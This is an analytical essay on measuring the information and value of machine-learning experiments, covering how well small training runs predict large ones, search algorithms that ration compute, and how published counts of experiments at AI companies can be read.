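Lindley's measure is meant for experiments whose purpose is "to gain knowledge about the world", but AI developers mostly run experiments to decide what to put into their next model. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome from making a decision after seeing a result instead of before. Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 105* gives the example of a system that predicts asteroid impacts, which has little benefit if nobody can act on its predictions.

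An experiment that gives fewer bits of information can be worth more money. Suppose a company is about to include a change in a $100 million training run, and there is a 1 percent chance that the change will ruin the run. A perfect check for this gives only 0.08 bits but saves $1 million on average. Another test might settle a question with two equally likely answers about a method the company has already abandoned. That test gives a full bit, but it is worth nothing to the company unless the answer could lead it to use the method again.

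Researchers can also use the value of information to decide when to stop. In the medical trials that *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) discusses, doctors should stop enrolling patients when the expected value of the next group's results falls below the cost of getting them. A company could apply the same rule to training runs if it could estimate how much money better decisions are worth. That is often hard, which is one reason to measure information in bits instead. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) treats information gain as one of many ways to score an experiment, and the right one depends on the experiment's purpose.

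### From small runs to the target scale

Most experiments use a much smaller model than the one they are meant to improve. A simple mathematical model shows how much these experiments can reveal about the larger model.

Let Δ be the effect of a change at the target scale, and δ its effect at a small scale. Before any tests, both are uncertain. Assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that δ has variance τ². Each small run measures δ with some random noise of variance σ². The information that *n* small runs give about Δ then follows in four steps:

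1. The average result of the *n* runs has variance τ² + σ²/*n*, because averaging reduces the noise but leaves the uncertainty about δ itself.
2. This average is related to Δ only through δ, so the squared correlation between the average and Δ is *r*² = ρ²τ²/(τ² + σ²/*n*).
3. For normal distributions, seeing the average reduces the variance of Δ to 1 − *r*² of what it was.
4. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the base-2 logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract the entropy after the runs from the entropy before them.

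The information gain is therefore

*I*(*n*) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²τ²/(τ² + σ²/*n*)).

As *n* grows, σ²/*n* shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). More small runs can't raise the gain above this limit, because the remaining uncertainty is about how the two scales differ.

Suppose ρ = 0.8 and σ² = τ², so the noise in one small run is as large as the uncertainty about the effect. For comparison, suppose Δ also has variance τ², and one full-scale run measures it directly with noise variance τ²/4.

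| Runs on one idea | Information about Δ | Remaining standard deviation of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| One small run | 0.28 bits | 82% |
| Ten small runs | 0.63 bits | 65% |
| Unlimited small runs | 0.74 bits | 60% |
| One full-scale run | 1.16 bits | 45% |

One small run gives about as much information as the test that moved the researcher's estimate from 50 percent to 80 or 20. The next nine add 0.35 bits between them, and all the runs after that could add only another 0.11. (The full-scale run can give more than one bit because Δ is a quantity, which has more possible values than yes and no.)

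The comparison depends heavily on the correlation ρ. If ρ is 0.95, ten small runs would give 1.24 bits, slightly more than the full-scale run. If ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of small runs would give only 0.21 bits. Small runs can match this full-scale run only if ρ is above about 0.89.

Runs that provide the same number of bits can also differ greatly in value. Suppose the standard deviation of a change's worth to the company is $1 million, and the company will adopt the change if its expected worth after testing is positive. If the expected worth before testing is zero, one small run is worth about $226,000 and one full-scale run about $357,000, before subtracting their costs. The company should choose the full-scale run only if it costs less than $131,000 more than the small run. If the expected worth before testing is instead a loss of $2 million, the small run still provides 0.28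 bits but is worth only about $30, because almost no result would make the change's expected worth positive.

### One idea or ten

The limit on what researchers can learn from small runs applies to each idea separately. If they test ten independent ideas with one small run each, they gain 10 × 0.28 = 2.8 bits in total, over four times as much as from ten small runs on one idea.

Ideas are rarely independent, especially when an agent generates variations on a theme. Suppose the ten ideas are so similar that their effects have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, in the same way at both scales. The total gain is then only about 1.0 bit. Here is how the cases compare if a full-scale run uses 100 times the compute of a small one:

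| Runs | Raw count | Compute | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small runs on one idea | 10 | 10 | 0.63 bits |
| Ten small runs on ten similar ideas | 10 | 10 | 1.0 bits |
| Ten small runs on ten independent ideas | 10 | 10 | 2.8 bits |
| One full-scale run | 1 | 100 | 1.16 bits |

Any weight that depends only on compute, including a power weight with any exponent α, gives the first three rows the same total. The full-scale run ranks last by raw count, first by compute, and second by information.

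A company can still have reason to test a new idea at full scale. The small tests provide 2.8 bits in total, but only 0.28 bits about each of the ten ideas. If the company has to decide about one idea, a full-scale run of it would provide 1.16 bits.

The information a run provides also depends on the runs before it. If researchers make ten small runs on an idea and then a full-scale run, the full-scale run adds 0.71 bits. If they do the full-scale run first, it adds 1.16 bits and the ten small runs then add only 0.18. The total is 1.34 bits either way, but an analyst can't work out a single run's weight without knowing which runs came before it.

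Real training runs show a similar gap between counts, compute and information. Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*, trained 472 language models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. They then fitted a small neural network to predict a model's results from its size, training time and data. They gave this predictor one complete run for each model size, plus a set of other runs that used a roughly fixed amount of compute:

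| Additional runs | Training steps per run | Share of variation predicted (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 0.69 |
| 22 | 130 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 85 | 0.82 |

From the first row to the last, the number of additional runs doubles while their total compute stays about the same. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, we can replace *r*² with *R*² in the formula above, and the information about each predicted result rises by 46 percent, from 0.85 to 1.24 bits. A raw count would therefore overstate the improvement, while weighting by compute would show almost none. The conversion is approximate, and these were very short training runs, so the percentage may not apply to other research.

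### Search algorithms that ration compute

Researchers who tune training settings automatically have faced this trade-off for years. To find a good configuration using as little compute as possible, they can try many briefly or a few for longer.

*Successive halving* is one of the simplest methods. It trains many configurations for a short time, discards the worst and gives the survivors more training. The original version discards half each time. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, describe a version that keeps the best third. With 81 configurations, and one pass through the training data as the unit of compute, it works like this:

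1. Train all 81 configurations for one unit each and measure their errors on data held back from training.
2. Keep the best 27 and train each of them for three units.
3. Keep the best nine and train each for nine units.
4. Keep the best three and train each for 27 units.
5. Train the best one for 81 units.

If every run starts from scratch, each round uses 81 units, for a total of 405. The total falls to 297 if the survivors continue from saved copies of the model. Training all 81 configurations to the end would take 6,561 units.

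The algorithm may discard a configuration that starts slowly but would have performed best by the end of training. With the same 405 units, a researcher could instead train five configurations fully. That would avoid this risk, but she would probably miss the best of the 81. Which plan finds the better configuration depends on how well early results predict final ones, and she usually doesn't know that in advance.

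Hyperband deals with this by running successive halving several times, each with a different number of starting configurations. In the example it runs five versions, from one that starts 81 configurations with one unit each to one that gives five configurations the full 81 units. When Li and colleagues tuned a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the version that started with 27 configurations did best. Hyperband as a whole did nearly as well, and using it doesn't require knowing beforehand which version is best. On three other sets of images, Hyperband was over 20 times as fast as trying configurations at random and training each one fully.

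Successive halving picks its configurations at random and never calculates what it expects to learn from them. *Bayesian optimisation* does. It builds a statistical model of how settings affect performance, including how uncertain each prediction is, and uses the model to choose the next run. The *multi-fidelity* version also chooses how large or long the run should be. (The fidelity of a run is how closely it resembles the full-scale one.)

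Takeno, Fukuoka and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Max-value Entropy Search and its parallelization*, choose the run with the highest value of

(information about the best achievable full-fidelity score) / (cost of the run).

The earlier example of a single idea shows the effect of dividing information by compute. If a full-scale run uses 100 times as much compute as a small one, the same rule places 12 small runs first. After those, another small run would add so little information that the full-scale run provides more per unit of compute.

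Takeno and colleagues measure information about the best score, so their method uses little compute to find out exactly how bad a poor configuration is. The 2.8 bits in the earlier table include a lot of that information. Their method can also run several tests at once, taking into account what the unfinished runs are likely to reveal so that it doesn't gather the same information twice. An agent that launches dozens of runs at the same time also needs a way to avoid this duplication.

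Many practical methods use expected improvement instead of information. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a run would beat the best result so far. Yen and colleagues divided it by compute to choose the data mixture, model size and training time of each run. Their method found the best mixture 2.6 times as fast as a version of Hyperband that always used the largest model, and 3.3 times as fast as random search. They measured these speedups on a simulator built from their 472 runs, so the speedups could differ in live training.

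*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its method tests settings on a small model from the same family as the target, divides expected improvement by time and uses successive halving to set the length of each run. It also stops a run early if its rewards collapse or the model changes too quickly. These measures made trials up to 14.9 times as fast as with existing methods. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the chosen settings gave an average accuracy of 79.7 percent on four tests, compared with 78.1 percent for an established method given the same time.

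*LLMSYS-HPOBench* (2026), a collection of tuning problems for language-model systems, compared several search methods and found that the benefit of multi-fidelity search, which relies partly on low-compute runs, is "not universal". According to the paper, a likely reason is that measurements that take more compute are not always closer to the true result in these systems. In such cases, a search method can learn less from a run that uses more compute.

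### Whose uncertainty, and about what

Any measure of information gain depends on what people believed before the experiment. In the earlier example, the researcher's uncertainty about the small-scale effect was as large as the noise in one run. If a colleague's uncertainty is three times as large, the same run gives him 0.62 bits instead of 0.28. Neither is mistaken, so the run has no single correct weight. Rainforth and colleagues also warn that the calculation is only as good as its model of how results arise. If researchers think ρ is 0.95 when it is 0.5, they will greatly overestimate how much they learn from small runs.

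Keeping beliefs up to date is also hard. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for surprising patterns in datasets. The system asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, tests the hypothesis by running code on the data, and asks again. If the model's average answer crosses 50 percent, the system records a surprise. About two-thirds of these surprises also surprised human experts.

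However, the system asked for the model's first opinion of each hypothesis as if no others had been tested. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the most relevant earlier findings before asking. They also defined surprise slightly differently, as a large enough shift in the average answer. The number of surprises per 200 hypotheses fell from about 85 to 53. Neuroscience experts reviewed only 44 surprising results and judged that earlier findings had largely implied 30 percent of them. Social science experts reviewed only 32 and judged the same of 25 percent.

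The 2026 paper then changed how the system chose hypotheses. The new version skipped those that earlier findings seemed to settle, and gave priority to those least like anything it had already tested. It ran the same number of experiments, so a raw count would not have changed, but it found 31 percent more results that were still surprising in light of the earlier ones.

A surprising result may still be useless, because a bug in the evaluation code or a mislabelled dataset can produce one. Failures are also easy to over-interpret. The essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* argues that a failed experiment provides little information by itself, because it might have tested only 0.1 percent of the ways to implement the idea. An analyst who assumes that each failure rules out a whole approach will therefore overstate what the researchers learned.

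People could also manipulate the numbers. If a company rewards researchers for information gained, someone who is 90 percent sure of a result has a reason to write down 50 percent. A test that settles the question then appears to give a full bit, when its true expected gain was 0.47 bits. She could raise her total further by testing many questions that nobody cares about.

### Recording predictions before each run

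Despite these problems, a company could roughly measure how much information its experiments provide by keeping a log of predictions. Before launching an experiment, the researcher writes down the question, how likely she thinks each answer is, and what she would do in each case. Afterwards she records the result, her new estimates and her decision. This might take her a few minutes, or an agent could write a first draft.

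The company can score the estimates once it knows the answer at the target scale. If the researcher gave the true answer a probability of *q*₀ before a small test and *q*₁ after it, the test's score is log₂(*q*₁/*q*₀), which is positive if the test moved her towards the truth. Suppose the test raised her probability that the filter helps at frontier scale from 50 to 80 percent. The test scores 0.68 bits if the filter does help and −1.32 bits if it doesn't.

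If she is right 80 percent of the time when she says 80 percent, her tests score 0.28 bits on average, which equals the information gain given at the start of this section. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains the general result that when forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, the expected improvement in score equals the information gain. But if she is right only 60 percent of the time, her tests score −0.12 bits on average, so they made her forecasts worse. An analyst who looked only at how far her estimates moved would still have credited each test with 0.28 bits.

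Scoring doesn't stop her from making her first estimate look too uncertain. The company could instead get that estimate from someone else or from a language model. If the model predicted the better of two changes as reliably as Ji and Ding's did when its judgments agreed, a run to settle such a comparison would add at most about 0.73 bits on average, and the company could cap the run's credit at that amount.

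Researchers rarely test an idea at the target scale after it fails at a small one, so they don't learn how often small tests reject good ideas. To find out, the company would have to test a few randomly chosen rejected ideas at a larger scale. This would be expensive near frontier scale, but most of these tests could be run at an intermediate scale.

Some useful measures need less effort. For projects in which every step has to work, *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* suggests starting with the step that would reveal a failure fastest. If a step takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*, its failure rate is ln(1/*p*)/*T*. A two-hour step with a 65 percent chance of success has about 25 times the failure rate of a 12-hour step with a 90 percent chance, so it should come first. The essay treats these probabilities as rough guesses and recommends recording time estimates next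 to the actual times, because people can learn to make better estimates within a few weeks.

The simplest measure is the number of experiments that changed a decision. To count them, the company needs researchers to log what they would do without each experiment, so that it can compare that plan with what they did afterwards. This measure leaves out useful confirmations, such as a safety check that finds nothing wrong, and gives large and small decisions equal weight. But it could still correct a misleading raw count. If a company ran 1,000 experiments in one quarter and 200 of them changed a decision, then ran 4,000 in the next and 220 did, its raw count would have quadrupled while the number of changed decisions rose by only 10 percent.

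## How well small runs predict large ones

The correlation model in the previous section used assumed values for ρ, the correlation between a change's effects at small and large scale. Several groups have tested how well the two scales agree by training models at both. They found that small runs predict some large-scale results better than others.

### Choosing between datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which training data will work better for a larger one. They prepared 25 datasets with different sources, filters and rules for removing duplicates, and on each they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter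 model, judged by ten multiple-choice tests. The share of pairs for which it did is the *decision accuracy*, which would be 50 percent by guessing.

Models with 150 million parameters got about 80 percent of the pairs right. All the models trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter model used about 2 percent of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, so it improved by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

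These figures imply an exponent α of about 0.33 for the power weight. If a researcher has no idea which of two datasets is better, a small comparison that is right 80 percent of the time gives her 0.28 bits of information. A full-scale comparison that settled the question would give 1 bit, or 3.6 times as much, for about 50 times the compute, and 50 to the power 0.33 is about 3.6. With that exponent, the 100,000-hour ablation from the first section would count as about 45 one-hour experiments, although nobody has checked the exponent over such a wide range.

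The exponent also depends on how researchers score the models. Small models fail nearly all programming problems, so it is hard to compare their training data by counting the problems they solve. When Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that small models assigned to correct solutions, decision accuracy on two programming tests rose from near chance to about 80 percent. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests. On several benchmarks, scores of this kind correctly predicted over 80 percent of pairs with 0.01 percent of the target compute, which would lower α to about 0.14.

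*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines why small runs predict large ones better on some benchmarks than on others. It defines a benchmark's *signal* as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. *Noise* is how much one model's score varies between copies saved near the end of its training, also divided by the average. If a group of small models averages 40 percent, with a best score of 44 and a worst of 36, the signal is 8/40, or 20 percent. If each model's score typically varies by one point, the noise is 2.5 percent and the signal-to-noise ratio is 8. If it varies by four points, the ratio is 2 and much of the models' ranking is due to chance.

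Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. A team can therefore learn more from the same runs by choosing benchmarks with a higher ratio, or by averaging each model's scores over several checkpoints.

Training settings can matter as much as the benchmark. For each model size, Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset, but a real development team would tune them to the data it had chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tuned their large models to each dataset in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, which covered 23 datasets and over 20,000 training runs. When small models were trained with standard learning rates, their ranking of the datasets had a correlation of less than 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned large models.

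One test compared a web dataset with a version that had duplicates removed more strictly. On a 125-million-parameter model, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version was better, so a researcher could have reached either conclusion from a reasonable small experiment.

Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. When each training step is tiny, its effect depends mostly on how similar the training data is to the test data, so datasets rank in much the same order at every model size. Larger steps have other effects that can outweigh the difference between two datasets. With low learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. In the correlation model, going from 0.75 to 0.92 raises the maximum information small runs can provide from about 0.6 bits to 1.35. The runs use as much compute as before, so a weight based on compute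 would not reflect this improvement.

### Ladders of model sizes

A comparison at one size can't show whether a dataset that is behind on small models would catch up on larger ones. To find out, researchers repeat the comparison on a *ladder*, a series of models of increasing size, and extend the trend to the target. The usual tool is a *scaling law*, a formula such as

*L* = *a*/*C*ᵇ + *E*,

where *L* is the model's prediction error, *C* is its training compute and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The researchers fit *a*, *b* and *E* to the small models and then calculate *L* for the large one. A further curve converts prediction error into a test score.

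Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method on their datasets. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. The curves for different datasets often crossed, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

Ladders are more useful for predicting how well a large model will perform. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to 3.2 billion parameters to predict the test scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. On four of the 30 benchmarks, including the widely used general-knowledge test MMLU, the error was around 2 to 3 percent of the true score. Ladders also help when a method's advantage changes with model size, as it may for optimisers.

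### Optimisers and their settings

An *optimiser* is the procedure for adjusting a model's parameters at each training step. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, and many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains models up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

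They tuned the optimisers unusually carefully. On smaller models, they adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped. They then re-tuned the scale-sensitive settings on more combinations of model size and data, and fitted a formula to predict the best values for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. They calculated an optimiser's speedup as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given prediction error, divided by the amount that optimiser needs.

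The largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4-fold, on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup had fallen to about 1.1-fold, and models trained with the alternative optimizers no longer did better on tests. Wen and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a standard amount of data.

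Many earlier claims of twofold speedups came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. On a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Optimizer rankings could also change during training, which is a risk for methods like successive halving that discard runs early.

Predicting large runs from small ones is difficult partly because the best learning rate changes with model size, and searching for it again at frontier scale would take far too much compute. *μTransfer* is a method for tuning a narrow model and reusing the settings on a wider one. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) traces the method to 2021 work by Yang and colleagues. μTransfer relies on scaling rules called μP, which are meant to make each training step change every layer's output by about the same amount, whatever the layer's width.

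Without such rules, a wider layer's outputs change too much in each training step, because each output adds up contributions from more inputs and the step tends to push these contributions in the same direction. For the Adam family of optimisers, the rule is to make the learning rate inversely proportional to the width. If 0.01 works best at width 256, the rule gives 0.01/16 = 0.000625 at width 4,096.

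Newer optimisers need different rules for scaling hyperparameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked these out for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. All three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when scaled correctly, but the advantage quickly disappeared when they weren't.

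The shrinking speedup that Wen and colleagues found may therefore come from the settings rather than the optimisers. They checked their predicted settings against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but the check they describe was for AdamW. Tuning errors greatly affect these estimates because prediction error falls so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2 percent difference in error can correspond to a 40 percent difference in estimated compute, which is as large as the whole speedup.

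μTransfer is not exact either. Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate could still drift with width, and that extra normalisation reduced the drift. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) also reports some drift for Muon, but the reused settings were nearly optimal anyway because small errors in the learning rate made little difference.

### Gains that grow with scale

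For some changes, small runs understate the benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures improvements by their *compute-equivalent gain*, *f*(*C*). A new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*, so a gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute. If *f* is the same at every *C*, a small run can measure it as well as a large one.

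Researchers removed modern components one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most components had a gain of less than 2. They also compared modern and early Transformers at several sizes, and the gap between the two hardly changed with size.

By contrast, the gain from switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers grew with compute. It was 7.9 at an easy target for prediction error and 29 at a harder one that required more compute. Extrapolating the trend to the compute of 2023 models gives a gain of 352. A small experiment would thus have shown that the Transformer was better but understated its advantage by a factor of more than 40. The extrapolation is very long, however, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters.

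The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. The 2020 scaling-law paper that gave the 6*ND* rule also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on data. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that they should increase both equally. The 2020 paper had used a ladder of small runs, which is supposed to protect against such errors, but later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of its models. The two recommendations give similar results within the range of the original experiments and diverge above it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale.

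They estimate that these two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. They add that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who screened ideas only on small models would discard such methods.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an experiment can be too short as well as too small. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a study that used over 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether short runs predict long ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the curve that the researchers fitted:

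*r* = *r*₀ + (*A* − *r*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ).

Here *r* is the model's score after compute *C*, *r*₀ is its starting score and *A* is the ceiling it approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two training recipes both start from zero and have *B* = 1. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches half of that after 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.7 but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half of that.

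| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 17,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

A researcher who compared scores after 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe for a long run. This can happen with real training settings. According to the survey, larger batches and longer answers slow a model's early progress but raise the highest score it can reach.

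Researchers can identify the better recipe early by fitting the curve, if training is stable and the run is long enough to show where the curve bends. In the study, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the curve the researchers had extrapolated. That run was as large as the ablation in the first section, but anyone who already trusted the curve would have learned little from it.

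The choice of model matters too. According to the survey, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

### Improvements found by AI agents

AI agents do most of their searching on small or low-compute models, so the benefit of their work depends on whether the improvements they find also help larger models. The 20 improvements from Karpathy's five-minute runs did speed up a larger model, but it was only somewhat larger.

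*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) instead tested whether improvements transfer to stronger models. An AI system repeatedly improved its own *harness*, the software that organises how a model plans and carries out research tasks. It chose among versions by testing them with Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model. The researchers then ran the first and last versions with two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

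On ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems, the final harness helped all three models. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score to 1,858, above the 1,796 that Fable 5 got with the original harness. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and the change for Fable 5, the strongest model there, was within one standard error. One possible reason is that Fable 5 already did some of what the new harness added.

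In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents chose data for further training of three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The best versions gained an average of 2.3 points across five subjects with one agent system and 0.6 with another, and lost 0.3 with a third. The agents helped the 3-billion-parameter model more than the two larger ones, though size alone may not explain this because the models also differ in other ways. Still, the results suggest that an agent's success on one model is weak evidence of how much it would help another.

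### Small experiments or near-frontier ones

Researchers disagree about what these patterns mean for AI progress as a whole. Some think most useful insight comes from runs near frontier scale. They point out that ideas often look good on small models but fail on larger ones, and that each change must work with everything else in a developer's training system. Some questions don't arise on small models. For example, reinforcement learning on hard problems needs a model that sometimes gets the answer right, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

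Others think many small experiments yield more per unit of compute, and that results from moderately smaller scales usually carry over. Transformers and mixtures of experts have stayed useful while training compute has grown enormously. If only near-frontier results counted, each large increase in scale would have made most earlier research worthless. A developer with many AI researchers but little compute could also aim for a smaller model and run many more realistic tests.

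*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence that small experiments can produce innovations used in large models. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which a single H100 could perform in 28 hours at the speed assumed earlier.

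However, Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts and most of the later tests at larger scale. A method that takes 28 hours to invent may take a thousand times as long to confirm. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used also grew about 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of frontier training compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned the near-frontier view into a formula. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is

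*E* = *x* × (research compute) / (training compute of its frontier models),

where *x* shows how far down in scale researchers can go and still trust the results. Suppose research compute is a third of training compute. If only full-size runs are informative, *x* is 1 and the company can afford a third of an experiment. If it can rely on runs a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000 and it can afford 333.

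*E* is a linear compute weight whose unit grows with the frontier. If research compute grows fourfold a year and frontier training compute grows fivefold, *E* falls by 20 percent a year, even though the company could run four times as many experiments of any fixed size. Better extrapolation methods, such as μTransfer, would raise *x* and could reverse the decline without more chips.

Whitfill and Wu then used data on four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers' labour can replace compute. When they treated total research compute as the input, they got an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that labour replaces compute easily. When they used near-frontier experiments instead, they got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, meaning that labour hardly replaces compute at all. They had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that the ratio of research to training compute was the same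 for every company in every year, so the data can't show which version is right.

Even if small experiments find the right methods, those methods may bring little benefit until models are larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that past algorithmic progress mostly favoured large scales. If this pattern were extreme, automated researchers could discover much better algorithms, but a developer would gain little from them until it had enough training compute to use them.

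In the experiments in this section, small runs usually identified the better option, at least when researchers tuned them well, but they were much worse at predicting the size of its advantage. They can also favor the wrong option, as the 2020 advice on model size showed. Most of the evidence on transfer also comes from runs that used far less compute than frontier models. The largest models in DataDecide used about 7×10²⁰ FLOP, while Barnett's figures imply that frontier models in 2025 used over 10,000 times as much.

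Developers can use both kinds of experiment to prepare for a main training run. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026), Ted Moskovitz, who leads a team studying scaling at Anthropic, says experiments are meant to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a big run.

### A weight for each kind of question

A company that uses the same exponent for all its research will probably give too much credit to some experiments and too little to others. These weights would fit the evidence better:

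| Question | What small runs showed | What they can miss | Suitable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data to use | The better dataset in about 80 percent of pairs | Close calls and the effects of tuning | A low exponent, around 0.3 or less |
| Which optimiser to use | Several alternatives beat a well-tuned AdamW | How much of the gain survives on larger models | Little credit until a tuned ladder shows the trend |
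| Which architecture to use | Transformers beat LSTMs | Most of the eventual gain | A higher exponent than for data |
| How to do reinforcement learning | The final score, once the curve bends | The ceiling, if the run stops early | Little credit for runs too short to fit the curve |

Only the exponent for data comes from a direct calculation, and it applies to targets of 1 billion parameters. A company could estimate the others from its own records by checking how often small runs of each kind agreed with later large ones.

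Whatever the exponent, a ladder should count as one experiment, just as a sweep does, because the conclusion comes from the trend across its runs. Suppose a researcher compares two methods at four sizes, using 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours per run. The eight runs use 2,222 GPU-hours in total. With α = 0.33, they score 35 if the company weights each run separately, but 13 if it adds up the compute before weighting it. With separate weighting, she could also raise her score by adding sizes to the ladder, even if they didn't improve the prediction.

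Most ideas are never tested at the largest size. If a company tests 100 ideas at the smallest size, then 30, 10 and 3 of them at successively larger sizes, it has made 143 comparisons but run 100 experiments. It could record each experiment under the largest size it reached, which gives counts of 70, 20, 7 and 3. If coding agents then let researchers test 200 ideas in the same time and still only three reached the largest size, readers would see that all the growth was in early screening.

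## What the published figures show under different weights

OpenAI has reported on its researchers' experiments twice. In September 2026, it wrote that experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year, and that August was the highest month since it began tracking them in January 2025. The rise was correlated with adoption of Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI added that its available compute had "grown significantly since 2025". OpenAI gave no growth rate in the text and didn't mention the size of the experiments.

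By November the series seems to have almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 described the chart in that month's report as "nearly completely leveled out", although researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900 percent since July. Lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, which taken naively would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity. The description of the chart is one forum user's impression, but it is compatible with the September statement, since a series can reach a record in August and then stay close to it.

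People often change the denominator when they repeat these figures. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that experiments per researcher had reached a record, and Grendel1209 also wrote "per researcher". OpenAI uses "researcher" for its whole research organisation, so experiments per researcher is a different ratio from the original. The two ratios can move in opposite directions, as in the invented week with ten newcomers. Kahn also described OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays of effort per human workday as days of research "output", although agents can work all day without producing anything useful.

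### Compute per person and compute per experiment

Suppose *P* active experimenters run *N* experiments, which use *C* GPU-hours in total. Then

*N*/*P* = (*C*/*P*) ÷ (*C*/*N*).

Experiments per person equal compute per person divided by the average compute per experiment. This is true by definition, so it can't show what caused a change, but it does mean that OpenAI's ratio can rise only if compute per person rises or the average experiment uses less compute.

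| What the company does | Compute per person | Average compute per experiment | Experiments per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys chips and runs more of the same experiments | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Keeps the same chips and halves its experiments | ×1 | ×0.5 | ×2 |
| Buys many chips and runs larger experiments | ×6 | ×3 | ×2 |
| Buys chips and uses them all for larger experiments | ×3 | ×3 | ×1 |

The first three companies would report the same growth in experiments per person. The fourth would report no growth, even though it tripled its compute per experimenter.

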